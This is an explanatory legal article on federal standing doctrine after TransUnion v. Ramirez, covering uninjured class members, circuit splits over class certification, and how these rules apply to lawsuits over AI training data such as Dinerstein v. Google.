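# TransUnion v. Ramirez, the historical-analog test, and uninjured class members in AI lawsuits

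## TransUnion v. Ramirez: what the Supreme Court decided

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, decided on 25 June 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled on who may sue for damages in federal court. Congress had given consumers a right to sue credit bureaus that mishandle their files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a violation of that right is not enough. Each person who seeks damages must also have suffered a concrete harm, meaning a real injury, whether tangible or intangible. The case was about credit reports, but people who sue AI companies over copied articles, recorded conversations or scanned faces often rely on similar statutes and often have no financial loss to point to, so they have to pass the same test.

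### Standing, class actions and Spokeo

Article III of the US Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has derived the doctrine of standing from those words. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can redress. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) explains that Congress cannot change these requirements. They bind only federal courts, so a state court may hear a suit that a federal court has to turn away.

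In a class action, a named plaintiff sues on behalf of many unnamed class members, who usually take no part in the case but share in any recovery. A judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. For a class that seeks damages, Rule 23(b)(3) requires that the questions common to all members outweigh those that differ from member to member, a requirement called predominance.

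Statutory damages are an amount set by statute for each violation, which a plaintiff can recover without proving how much they lost. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at issue in *TransUnion*, a consumer can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation. A single claim of that size is hardly worth a lawyer's time, but a class of eight thousand could recover as much as $8 million, before any punitive damages, so the defendant has a strong reason to ask how many class members were actually harmed.

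The Court had started on that question five years earlier, in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo, a data broker, published a profile of a Virginia man named Thomas Robins. Fortune (2016) reported that the profile wrongly described him as married, affluent, in his fifties and with a graduate degree. Robins sued under the same credit-reporting law, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit go ahead. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling by six votes to two because, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*, the lower court had treated two separate requirements as one. An injury must be particularized, meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally, and it must also be concrete. Justice Samuel Alito gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that affects one person in particular but does no concrete harm.

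In *Spokeo*, the Court said that an intangible harm can be concrete and told judges to look for a "close relationship" between the claimed harm and one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a ground for suit. This is the historical-analog test. The Court did not say how much weight judges should give Congress. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court*, a commentary by an advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, criticized the Court for again avoiding the larger question of whether Congress can create standing just by writing into a statute that anyone may sue. Lower courts struggled to apply the Court's guidance. The Congressional Research Service mentions two appeals over card numbers on shop receipts. The Eleventh Circuit found no concrete harm in a receipt that showed ten digits, but the D.C. Circuit found concrete harm in one that showed sixteen.

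### A name on the Treasury's list

TransUnion is one of the three large American credit bureaus. It sold businesses an add-on to its credit reports that warned them when a customer's name appeared on the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom American companies may not deal. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* notes that the company flagged people based only on their names. It did not check even their dates of birth. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the majority opinion that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

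One of them was Sergio Ramirez, who went to a Nissan dealer in California in February 2011 to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead. Ramirez asked TransUnion for a copy of his file and received two mailings a day apart. The first contained the credit file but did not mention OFAC, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The second told him that he was a potential match for names on the list, but left out the summary of consumer rights that the law requires with each disclosure. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and canceled a trip to Mexico.

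He then sued on behalf of himself and everyone in the same position, 8,185 people in all. He argued that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate, had not given consumers their complete files on request, and had not enclosed the summary of rights with each mailing. The two sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, to potential creditors between 1 January and 26 July 2011, according to the law firm Wiley's *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split* (2021). There was no evidence that reports on the other 6,332 had gone to anyone, and this difference later decided most of the case.

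The jury awarded every member of both groups $984.22 in statutory damages, close to the legal maximum, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of just over $60 million. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed with TransUnion that every class member must have standing by the time a court awards individual damages, but it found that all 8,185 did, according to Justia's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). However, it cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, or $3,936.88 per member, according to *9th Circuit cuts jury award against TransUnion* (2020) from CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association. Judge Margaret McKeown dissented in part. She thought class members had standing only if TransUnion had disclosed their information to a third party, according to Impact Fund's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Article III Class Action Standing*. The Supreme Court adopted a position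 close to hers a year later.

After the cut, each member stood to receive $984.22 + $3,936.88 = $4,921.10. For all 8,185 people, that makes about $40.3 million, the award under review in the Supreme Court. For the 1,853 alone, it makes about $9.1 million, so the ruling eliminated more than three quarters of the award. The $9.1 million is a maximum, because the jury had set a single sum for three violations and nearly all of the 1,853 kept only one of their three claims. The Supreme Court sent the case back without calculating a new award.

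### Which harms count

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Kavanaugh's opinion. The ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision* uses the opinion's sentence "No concrete harm, no standing" to summarize it.

The opinion starts from the historical-analog test. Physical injury and loss of money qualify easily. Among intangible harms, Kavanaugh listed three that courts have long recognized: damage to reputation, disclosure of private information, and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into somebody's private affairs). He added harms that the Constitution itself specifies, such as infringement of free speech. A plaintiff with some other intangible harm has to find a close historical or common-law analog for it. Kavanaugh wrote, "An injury in law is not an injury in fact" (quoted in Alston & Bird, 2021). According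 to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Congress may "elevate" a harm that already exists in the world and make it a ground for suit, but it may not create an injury just by passing a law.

For the claim about careless procedures, the analog was defamation. A business that receives a report labeling a customer a potential terrorist thinks worse of that customer, and courts have long treated such damage to reputation as a reason to sue, so the 1,853 had standing. TransUnion objected that its alerts were not literally false, because they used only the phrase "potential match", and that a true statement cannot defame anyone. The majority rejected this argument because, as Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) recounts, the new harm need not be an "exact duplicate" of the old one, and a misleading label was close enough.

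The other 6,332 class members lost under the same comparison. Defamation requires publication, which means that somebody other than the victim has to receive the statement. Kavanaugh compared the alerts in these people's files to a letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer, which harms nobody unless it is sent, however insulting it is. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had published the alerts by showing them to its own employees and to the vendors that printed its mailings. Kavanaugh answered in a footnote that they had raised this argument too late, and that American courts had not traditionally treated such disclosures as publication anyway.

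The majority was relaxed about one element of defamation (falsity) but strict about another (publication) because the test compares harms, not the elements of a legal claim. A misleading label can damage a reputation much as a false one does, but only if someone reads it. The opinion gives no general method for deciding which features of the old harm a new one must share, and lower courts have since disagreed about how close the analog has to be.

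The two claims about the mailings failed for everyone except Ramirez. Class members had received the information, but in two envelopes and without a second copy of the summary of their rights. Kavanaugh called these bare procedural violations. There was no evidence that anyone but Ramirez had even opened the envelopes, or that the format had confused them or kept them from correcting their files. The federal government argued in its own brief that a person who does not get information the law entitles them to has suffered an "informational injury". The Court rejected that argument too. It held that its earlier informational cases were about people who never received the information at all, and that these plaintiffs had not shown that any gap in what they received had consequences for them. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) counts this among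 the decision's new limits on plaintiffs.

| Claim | Ramirez | The other 1,852 whose reports went out | The 6,332 whose reports did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless procedures | Standing | Standing | No standing |
| Incomplete file on request | Standing | No standing | No standing |
| Missing summary of rights | Standing | No standing | No standing |

### Risk of future harm

The 6,332 also argued that even if nobody had seen their alerts yet, TransUnion could have sent them out the next time a lender asked. *Spokeo* had stated that a "risk of real harm" can be concrete, and the Ninth Circuit had relied on this reasoning when it found a "material risk" to every member of the class.

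Kavanaugh replied that whether a risk of harm is enough for standing depends on what the plaintiff asks for. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an injunction, a court order that stops the harm before it happens. Damages compensate for harm already suffered, so a plaintiff who seeks them must show either that the risk materialized or that exposure to it caused some separate harm. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver swerving across the lanes. If she arrives safely, she has no reason to sue.

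The separate harm could perhaps be emotional, such as the distress of knowing that one's credit file contains a terrorist alert. In a footnote, the Court took no position on whether distress would be enough. It did not have to decide, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the 6,332 class members even knew about the alerts. The open question matters for data-breach and privacy suits, where plaintiffs often know about the exposure and say that it worries them.

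Caldwell and Batalden (2026), in *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On*, observe that federal courts have cited *TransUnion* more than 5,000 times but have seldom referred to its broad rule on the risk of future harm. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule only recently, in *Salhotra v. Simpson Manufacturing Company, Inc.* (2026). Homeowners sued the maker of galvanized connectors and hurricane straps in their houses, claiming that the parts would corrode and fail too early. The court found the allegations that some parts had already failed too conclusory. That left only the prospect of failure, and the homeowners could not seek damages for a "mere risk of future harm". They also had not properly alleged that they overpaid for the product, which would have been a present financial injury.

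The homeowners also lacked standing to seek an injunction, because they had not alleged that harm was "certainly impending". *Salhotra* therefore illustrates both halves of the rule, but it is weak authority because the ruling on standing takes up little more than a paragraph of an unpublished memorandum that does not bind later panels. All three judges agreed on standing, though; the one partial dissent concerned sanctions against the homeowners' lawyers.

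### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas, who usually sides with the conservative majority, wrote the main dissent, joined by the three liberal justices, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Thomas wrote that courts at the founding distinguished between duties owed to a particular person and duties owed to the community at large. Someone suing over a public wrong, such as the overgrazing of common land, had to show some damage of their own, but someone suing over a private right had to show only that the defendant had violated it. A landowner, for example, could sue a trespasser who had done no damage. Congress followed the same principle from the beginning. The Copyright Act of 1790 let authors collect fifty cents for every infringing sheet without proving that the copying had cost them a sale.

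On this view the whole class had standing, because each bureau owes duties to each consumer under the credit-reporting law, and TransUnion violated those duties to each of the 8,185 class members. Thomas wrote that its conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". He also argued that the majority's own approach threatened the separation of powers. If judges may discard a right that Congress created because they find the harm too slight, then "courts alone have the power to sift and weigh harms" (quoted in Roll Call, 2021).

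Kavanaugh answered with two arguments, which Amy Howe summarizes in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*. First, courts may decide only real disputes, and a suit by someone who has lost nothing is not one. Second, the President and the executive branch decide when to enforce federal law against a company that has broken it, and private plaintiffs who have suffered no harm are not accountable to voters for that choice. Kavanaugh gave the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbor's land in violation of a federal statute that allows anyone to sue. The neighbor could sue, but a Hawaii resident who has never been near the factory could not, because that person has no injury. On the history, he replied that older cases rarely discuss "injury in fact" because Congress seldom authorized suits by unharmed people before the twentieth century.

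The Hawaii example works better against the claim that Congress may let anybody sue over anything than against Thomas's narrower private-rights theory. His theory would also turn the Hawaii resident away unless the statute gave that person an individual right. TransUnion's violation directly involved the 6,332 class members, since the alerts were in their own files. The majority's remaining objection is that if an individual right is enough for standing, Congress can get around Article III by calling any public duty an individual right. The two opinions disagree over whether that concern justifies turning away people to whom TransUnion so plainly owed the duty.

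Kagan, in a separate dissent that Breyer and Sotomayor joined, did not go as far as Thomas. She accepted from *Spokeo* that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when Congress has created an individual right. But she argued that Congress is better placed than judges to notice new kinds of harm and to judge which risks are serious, so courts should override its decision only when it could not reasonably have thought that the suit would help to compensate or prevent a harm. Taft's *"No Concrete Harm, No Standing" To Sue in Federal Court* quotes her as expecting this approach to give the same result as Thomas's "in all but highly unusual cases."

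Kagan's best point was about the facts. She asked why it was so speculative that TransUnion, a company in the business of selling credit reports, would sell these. The agreed figures support her, since TransUnion had sent out the reports of more than one in five class members in less than seven months. Kavanaugh replied that the plaintiffs had the chance to prove at trial that the other reports were likely to be sent too, and had not done so. He conceded that judges should respect Congress's views, but held that they must still decide for themselves whether a harm is real. That reply is strongest on damages, since compensation is for what has already happened. It is weaker against Kagan's suggestion that Congress may want damages to deter companies from taking the risk.

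Thomas suggested that the ruling might be a pyrrhic victory for TransUnion. It left the consumers' statutory rights intact but barred some of the people who hold them from suing in federal court. State courts remain open to them, and a company sued there may be unable to move the case to federal court, because the plaintiffs lack federal standing.

### Footnote 4

The majority held that every class member must have standing to recover individual damages. In *TransUnion* a jury had already heard the evidence, so the justices could examine what each group had proved at trial. Most class actions never reach trial. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Significant Decision* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Ninth Circuit extended the requirement to summary judgment, a ruling before trial that the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury. Certification usually comes even earlier, and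 in footnote 4 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether every member must demonstrate standing before a judge certifies the class.

The footnote cites one earlier case, *Cordoba v. DIRECTV*, in which the Eleventh Circuit had overturned the certification of a damages class. The Class Defense Blog (2021), whose publisher had represented DIRECTV, read the citation as a signal. The problem in *Cordoba* was predominance. If a court has to examine members one at a time to find out who was harmed, the individual questions may outweigh the common ones. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter in *Laboratory Corp. v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding it.

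## Laboratory Corp. v. Davis: may a class include people who were not harmed?

In 2017 Labcorp, which runs diagnostic laboratories, installed touchscreen kiosks for self-check-in at its patient centers. Blind patients could not use the screens without help, though they could still check in at the front desk. Some of them sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act and California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which sets minimum statutory damages of $4,000 per violation. According to Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* (2025), a Supreme Court case, the class could have claimed up to about $500 million a year, which equals 125,000 violations at $4,000 each.

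In May 2022 the trial court certified a damages class of legally blind people in California who had visited a Labcorp center and were denied "full and equal enjoyment" of its services because the kiosks were inaccessible. Labcorp objected that this definition included people who had lost nothing, such as blind patients who would have ignored even an accessible kiosk because they dislike kiosks or prefer to talk to someone at the desk.

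Labcorp asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal immediately. In August 2022, while that request was pending, the trial court reworded the class definition to cover legally blind people who, because of their disability, "were unable to use" the kiosks. The court said the new wording did not materially change the class. The Ninth Circuit then upheld the May order, reasoning that a court may certify a class even if it "potentially includes more than a de minimis number of uninjured class members" (*de minimis* means too small to matter). At the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs argued that the case was moot because the August order had replaced the May one, so Labcorp was challenging an order that no longer had any effect.

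On 5 June 2025 the Court dismissed the case as improvidently granted, meaning that it chose not to decide a case it had agreed to hear. It gave no reason in its one-sentence dismissal. Kavanaugh presumed that his colleagues wanted to avoid the mootness argument, which is probably right, but no other justice confirmed it. The dismissal set no precedent on mootness or uninjured class members, and it left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place, so the kiosk class survived.

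### Kavanaugh's dissent and the replies to it

Only Justice Kavanaugh dissented. He thought the mootness argument was insubstantial because Labcorp had appealed the only order it could. Ninth Circuit precedent allows an immediate appeal only from an order that materially changes a class, and the trial court had said that its August order did not.

On the main question, Kavanaugh relied on Rule 23's predominance requirement, not Article III. In his view, a class that includes both injured and uninjured people fails that requirement because the two groups cannot share an injury. The federal government had taken the same position.

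This argument is brief for a question that has divided the appeals courts for years. Predominance compares common questions with individual ones, and one uninjured person among ten thousand hardly changes the result. Kavanaugh's rule has no exception for small numbers, but in a footnote he left open whether there could be one, because the Ninth Circuit had approved classes with more than a few uninjured members. Some individual questions can also be settled without separate hearings. In *TransUnion*, the two sides agreed before trial which 1,853 reports had gone out. Determining who was harmed is harder when a company has no such records, which can happen in suits on behalf of everyone whose voice or face an AI product captured.

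He also argued that uninjured members inflate the possible damages, and that a company facing $500 million a year may settle a weak case because it cannot risk losing at trial. The company then passes on the cost, he said, through higher prices, lower wages or lower returns for people with retirement accounts. The grocery company Kroger repeats this argument in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take up the same question again. The petition quotes a Ninth Circuit judge who called the class-action trial "almost extinct".

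Defenders of broad classes reply that a court can check standing later, as long as it does so before anyone is paid. The best-known version of this argument is Judge Richard Posner's in the Seventh Circuit case *Kohen v. Pacific Investment Management Co.* (2009), a suit that accused PIMCO of cornering a futures market. PIMCO wanted the trial judge to work out who had lost money before certifying the class. Posner objected that "in effect the trial would precede the certification" (quoted in The UCL Practitioner's *Seventh Circuit decision bearing on standing*, 2009). He said one member with a plausible claim to damages was enough. His reasoning is logical and consistent with *TransUnion*, which requires standing in order to *recover*. It is less convincing as an answer to Kavanaugh's point about settlement, because the later check seldom happens if nearly every certified case settles.

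A broad class can also help the defendant. A judgment binds everyone in a certified class who has not opted out, so a company that wins is protected against all of them, including those who were never hurt. If the class were instead defined as "everyone whom the defendant unlawfully harmed", a win for the defendant would mean that the class had no members, and the judgment would bind nobody. Lawyers call this a fail-safe class, and several appeals courts prohibit it, so plaintiffs cannot always exclude uninjured members by writing injury into the definition.

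Kroger uses the binding effect to argue for its own side. If certification can bind unnamed members, the court is already exercising power over them and needs jurisdiction to do so. This is a serious difficulty for the defenders. A court that cannot hear an uninjured person's claim may not be able to reject it on the merits either, in which case the defendant is less protected than it seems. This would matter most in state courts, where such a person might still be able to sue. Footnote 4 of *TransUnion* left the point open. Davis, Cramer and May (2018) had already asked, in *The Puzzle of Class Actions with Uninjured Members*, how a run of decisions allowing such classes fitted with standing and due process.

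### How many uninjured members are too many?

The appeals courts have taken roughly three approaches. Some allow no uninjured members, some allow a few, and some allow many as long as the court can remove them later.

| Case | Appeals court | Share of class uninjured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denney* (2006) | Second Circuit | None, on the court's view of injury | Class upheld |
| *Asacol* (2018) | First Circuit | About 10% | Class rejected |
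| *Rail Freight* (2019) | D.C. Circuit | Nearly 13% | Class rejected |
| *Mr. Dee's* (2025) | Fourth Circuit | 32% | Class rejected |
| *Olean* (2022) | Ninth Circuit | Potentially about a third, according to the dissent | Class upheld |
| *Kohen* (2009) | Seventh Circuit | Not determined | Class upheld |

The Second Circuit set the strictest rule in *Denney v. Deutsche Bank AG* in March 2006: "no class may be certified that contains members lacking Article III standing." The clients had bought tax shelters that the Internal Revenue Service later declared illegal. Two of them objected to a settlement, arguing that several hundred class members could no longer be audited in the ordinary way and that several dozen more had never completed the transaction. The court still upheld the class because everyone in it had received the bad advice and acted on it, and the complaint alleged that they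 had paid excessive fees and missed legitimate tax savings.

Two features of *Denney* make its rule less strict. Class members do not have to submit evidence of their own standing, as long as the class is defined so that everyone in it would have standing. The Second Circuit also took a broad view of injury, which could include "the fear or anxiety of future harm". *TransUnion* has since narrowed what counts as injury in damages claims, so the same rule could exclude more classes today than it did in 2006.

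Kroger relies mainly on two antitrust cases for the middle approach. In *In re Asacol*, the First Circuit reversed the certification of a class in which around 10% of the members, or thousands of people, were uninjured. In *In re Rail Freight*, the D.C. Circuit was willing to assume that a small number of uninjured members might be acceptable, but held that nearly 13% was too many. Kavanaugh's footnote describes both decisions similarly and adds that there must be a manageable way to identify and remove the uninjured members, a condition that matters as much as the percentage.

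Judge Wilkinson's opinion in *Mr. Dee's Inc. v. Inmar, Inc.* (2025) shows most clearly how hard it can be to define a class of the right size. Manufacturers accused a coupon-processing company of fixing shipping fees. Their expert found an observable overcharge for 5,280 manufacturers but not for another 2,533, so a class of all 7,813 was 32% uninjured. The plaintiffs also proposed a class limited to manufacturers that paid more, with 3,219 injured members and only 65 uninjured ones. That class left out more than 2,000 manufacturers with apparently valid claims, and the trial court rejected it because the cutoffs came from the expert's model rather than the defendant's conduct. The plaintiffs then tried listing the 5,280. The trial court called this a fail-safe class, and the Fourth Circuit rejected it for the more basic reason that a list of names does not define a class.

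The Fourth Circuit affirmed all three refusals. It called 32% "much too high" regardless of how the Supreme Court might decide *Laboratory Corp.*, which was then pending. But the opinion does not set a maximum. The judges were reviewing the trial court's decision only for abuse of discretion, and they also noted that manufacturers had different policies on whether to pay the fees, which raised further individual questions.

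At the permissive end, the full Ninth Circuit held in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022) that a court may certify a class that "potentially" includes more than a few uninjured people. Judge Kenneth Lee, dissenting, objected that about one in three class members might have suffered no injury. The word "potentially" matters because a class in which a third of the members might turn out to be unharmed differs from one in which the plaintiffs' own expert cannot find harm to a third of them. The percentages in the table are therefore not strictly comparable.

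*Kohen* also treats a class as too broad if it includes a "great many" people whom the defendant's conduct did not injure, though the Seventh Circuit later said that there is no precise measure of "a great many". The middle and permissive approaches therefore differ partly in degree. They also differ in the burden they impose, because the First and D.C. Circuits want to see in advance how uninjured members will be removed, while the Ninth is more willing to leave that for later.

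Kroger wants the Court to take its case, and at least two of its placements of circuits in the split are open to question. It describes the Fourth Circuit as moving toward the middle approach but does not mention *Alig v. Rocket Mortgage*, decided three weeks before *Mr. Dee's*. Inside Class Actions' *Fourth Circuit Concludes TransUnion Demands Evidence of Injury for All Class Members* (2025) reads *Alig* as requiring evidence, at certification, that each member of a damages class has been injured, which would be stricter than *Denney*. But the court in *Mr. Dee's* cited *Alig* only for the importance of standing and treated the question as open, so the Fourth Circuit's position is unclear.

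Kroger also puts the D.C. Circuit in the middle group, but McLaughlin and McGovern (2020), in *Corporate Litigation*, listed it with the Second and Eighth Circuits among the courts that require every class member to have standing. They relied on a 2013 ruling in *Rail Freight* that plaintiffs must be able to prove with common evidence that all class members were injured. Kroger quotes the same ruling but presents it as a strict reading of predominance, which seems more accurate. The circuits do disagree, but they do not fall neatly into three groups. The Fifth Circuit, for example, declined again in 2026 to choose an approach.

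### Healy v. Milliman: when the evidence is due

In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit qualified its permissive approach in *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.* (2026), an opinion by Judge Sidney Thomas. The case involves the same credit-reporting law as *TransUnion* and a similar mistake. Milliman sells life insurers reports on applicants' medical histories, with red, yellow and green flags for risk. It matches most records by social security number, but also uses "fuzzy matching", which can pull in a record with a similar name even if the social security number is different. James Healy, who was healthy, applied for life insurance in 2020. Milliman's report attributed another person's liver disease and diabetes to him, and the insurer turned him down.

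Healy sued for himself and for others whose reports contained someone else's medical information. To find them, his lawyers picked out 311,226 reports in which the Social Security numbers conflicted and at least one record carried a yellow or red flag. After the trial court certified the class, Milliman sought summary judgment, arguing that a conflicting number does not prove the medical record is wrong. The number might belong to the family member who holds the insurance policy. The trial court agreed and dismissed the class's claim because Healy had no "direct evidence" of injury across the class.

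The appeals court reversed, but it accepted part of Milliman's argument. Its reasoning follows a damages suit from beginning to end:

1. Before certification, it is enough that one named plaintiff has standing. *TransUnion* left this Ninth Circuit rule undisturbed.
2. At summary judgment after certification, there must be evidence of standing for the unnamed members too. They do not yet have to prove that they were injured, only to produce enough evidence that a reasonable jury could find that they were.
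3. At trial, they have to prove it, as the class in *TransUnion* did.

Healy had argued that unnamed members could wait to prove standing until the court awarded individual damages. Judge Thomas replied that in *TransUnion* the Supreme Court looked for evidence about those members in the trial record, not in the results of a later claims process. The Court also said that plaintiffs must support standing with the kind of evidence each stage of a case requires, and summary judgment is one of those stages.

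The trial court erred by requiring too much proof at that stage. Plaintiffs may use circumstantial evidence, which lets a jury infer a fact without direct proof of it. The mismatched numbers were evidence of this kind, since the trial judge had called them "indicative" of a misattributed record. Healy did not have to show that a mismatch *necessarily* meant an error. The panel sent the case back for the trial court to apply the right standard and did not decide whether the evidence was enough.

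*Healy* gives defendants a way to challenge a certified class before trial, which addresses some of Kavanaugh's concern. It helps less when a company settles earlier, because the opinion repeats an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that allegations of injury across the class are sufficient if a case settles before certification or summary judgment. There is also a practical problem in identifying who was injured. A jury might reasonably infer that most of the 311,226 reports contained someone else's records, but it would not know which ones, and *TransUnion* forbids damages for the rest. The panel did not have to address this problem.

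### The next petitions

The Supreme Court has since twice declined to return to the question. It denied review in *State Farm v. Jama* in June 2025 and, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda* (2026) records, in a case about the diabetes drug Actos on 23 March 2026. A denial of review is not a ruling on whether the lower court was right. The Actos case was also a poor test of the permissive rule. Kroger notes that each class member, an organization that had paid for the drug, had at least a 98.5% chance of having been injured. However, Mealey's *Third-Party Payer Class Tells High Court That Review Not Needed In Certification* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit recognized that nobody could calculate how many members were unharmed.

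Kroger's own case is about ten-cent bottle deposits that its Fred Meyer stores in Oregon charged on certain orange juice cartons in 2018. The plaintiffs say that, under state law, those cartons could not be returned for the deposit. They want $200 in statutory damages for each ten-cent loss. Fred Meyer had given at least 1,275 refunds on the cartons, equal to 11.6% of the deposits it collected. Kroger argues that customers who got their money back before the suit began were not injured, and that it has no records showing who they are.

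The 11.6% is a share of deposits, not people. Kroger treats 1,275 refunds as 1,275 uninjured class members, but someone who bought five cartons and got a refund on one would still be forty cents short. The trial court went further and found that everyone in the class was injured at the moment of purchase, whatever happened later. The Ninth Circuit affirmed certification without relying on that theory in *Solano v. the Kroger Co.*, an unpublished decision of 19 May 2026. It cited *Healy* for the rule that one named plaintiff's standing is enough at this stage. It added that finding out who had received a refund might be an individual inquiry, but "not a particularly involved one".

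Kroger calls its case an ideal one for the Supreme Court, mainly because the trial court has paused the proceedings and has not changed the class definition, so the problem that kept the Court from deciding *Laboratory Corp.* should not recur. But if the justices agreed with the trial court that a refund does not undo an injury, the class would have no uninjured members, and the Court would again have no need to decide whether a class may include such people.

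The plaintiffs at first waived their right to respond to the petition, No. 26-244. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *The Kroger Co. v. Elisha Solano* (2026), the Court requested a response from them on 3 September and later extended the deadline twice, to 4 December 2026. The docket shows no decision on whether the Court will hear the case. Meanwhile, the Ninth Circuit is considering *Pepper v. Apple Inc.* (2026). In its coalition brief in that case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Ninth Circuit to require a workable plan for removing uninjured members before a court certifies a class. Such a rule would bring the Ninth Circuit closer to the First and D.C. Circuits without any action by the Supreme Court.

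## Suits over AI training data: Dinerstein, Raw Story and The Intercept

A named plaintiff needs a concrete harm of their own before a court will consider who else belongs in the class, and suits over AI training data can end at this step. *TransUnion* required a "close relationship" between the plaintiff's harm and one that courts have traditionally recognized, but not an exact match. It left unclear whether the plaintiff's harm must share every essential element of the traditional legal claim or only be the same kind of harm.

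### Matching elements or the same kind of harm

The Eleventh Circuit took the stricter view in *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services* (2022). A debt collector had sent details of Richard Hunstein's debt, including that it came from his son's medical treatment, to a mailing company that would print and send a collection letter. Hunstein sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which restricts whom a collector may tell about a debt. He compared his harm to public disclosure of private facts, a long-established ground for suit. The full court ruled against him 8 to 4. The older claim requires publicity, and the majority saw none in a transfer from one company to another. Without that essential element, it found no comparable harm. Judge Kevin Newsom argued in dissent that telling a few strangers about a debt causes the same kind of harm as telling the public, but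 to a lesser degree.

In *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had compared only the kind of harm, not its degree. AT&T had sent a man five unwanted survey texts. Amy Coney Barrett, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion and compared the nuisance to intrusion upon seclusion. She accepted that a few texts might be too minor an annoyance for a suit at common law, the body of law judges have built up case by case. He still had standing, because Congress may let people sue over a smaller amount of a harm that courts already recognize.

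Both sides can cite *TransUnion*. Justice Kavanaugh referred to *Gadelhak* with approval, but he also denied standing to 6,332 class members because one element of defamation, publication, was missing. These two positions are consistent if a missing element defeats standing only when it is part of the harm itself. Publication is part of the harm in defamation, because a letter that stays in a drawer damages nobody's reputation. The rule that an intrusion must be highly offensive, by contrast, only sets how much harm a person must tolerate before suing. *Hunstein* is difficult because publicity might be what makes a disclosure harmful, or it might only be the point at which courts used to consider the harm serious enough to sue over.

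### Dinerstein v. Google

In December 2016 the University of Chicago and its medical center agreed to give Google the records of all adult patient visits between January 2010 and June 2016. Google and the university wanted to train software that would predict patients' medical needs. The agreement required the university to remove direct identifiers other than the dates of treatment, and it prohibited Google from trying to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued Google and the university for himself and a proposed class of patients. The trial judge thought he had standing for most of his claims but dismissed them for other reasons. In *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), an opinion by Chief Judge Diane Sykes, the Seventh Circuit held that he had no standing for any of the claims.

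Dinerstein's main theory was that the transfer itself invaded his privacy, even if Google never identified him. He had abandoned intrusion upon seclusion and relied instead on breach of medical confidentiality, a claim that several states recognize but Illinois does not. Sykes answered that "invasion of privacy" covers four separate torts (civil wrongs) and that *TransUnion* requires a plaintiff to pick "a particular common-law analogue". She thought the closest was publicity given to private life, but Dinerstein could not cite a case allowing such a suit over anonymized information.

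Dinerstein replied that the records were not really anonymous, because doctors' free-text notes often mention a patient's age, home or family. He cited a talk by a university official about the weaknesses of the "typical" process for removing identifiers. The court found nothing in the complaint to connect those weaknesses to the process the university had used. The agreement provided for removing only "the majority" of identifiers, but the court read it as leaving no identifiers except dates. If that reading is right, the theory probably fails under *Gadelhak* too, since a record that nobody can link to a patient does not expose the patient even slightly.

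Dinerstein's second theory was that Google could identify him later. He had carried a phone with Google apps through both hospital stays, and he argued that the company could match its location data to the dates in the records. *TransUnion*'s rule on future risk defeated this argument for damages. For an injunction, the risk had to be imminent, and Dinerstein did not allege that Google had taken any step toward identifying him or intended to. The court contrasted two of its earlier cases about stolen credit-card numbers, in which the risk was obvious because hackers steal card numbers to use them, whereas Google had promised not to identify patients. This is a sensible reading of the complaint, but it would require patients to allege what Google was doing with the data internally before they had any right to its documents.

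Dinerstein also claimed two kinds of financial loss. First, he said he had overpaid for care that was supposed to come with confidentiality. The court declined to extend that theory beyond defective products, and it found it implausible that the hospital had charged a confidentiality fee, especially since he had signed a form allowing research use. Second, he said the university owed him a share of what it received for the data, a perpetual license to use the resulting models for its own noncommercial research. But the form ruled out compensation, and under Illinois law the records belong to the medical provider, not the patient. The Seventh Circuit had also already held in *Silha v. ACT* (2015) that an injury must rest on the plaintiff's loss and not solely on the defendant's gain. Many people object to AI training because a company has made money from something of theirs, but in the Seventh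 Circuit that alone does not give them standing to sue in federal court.

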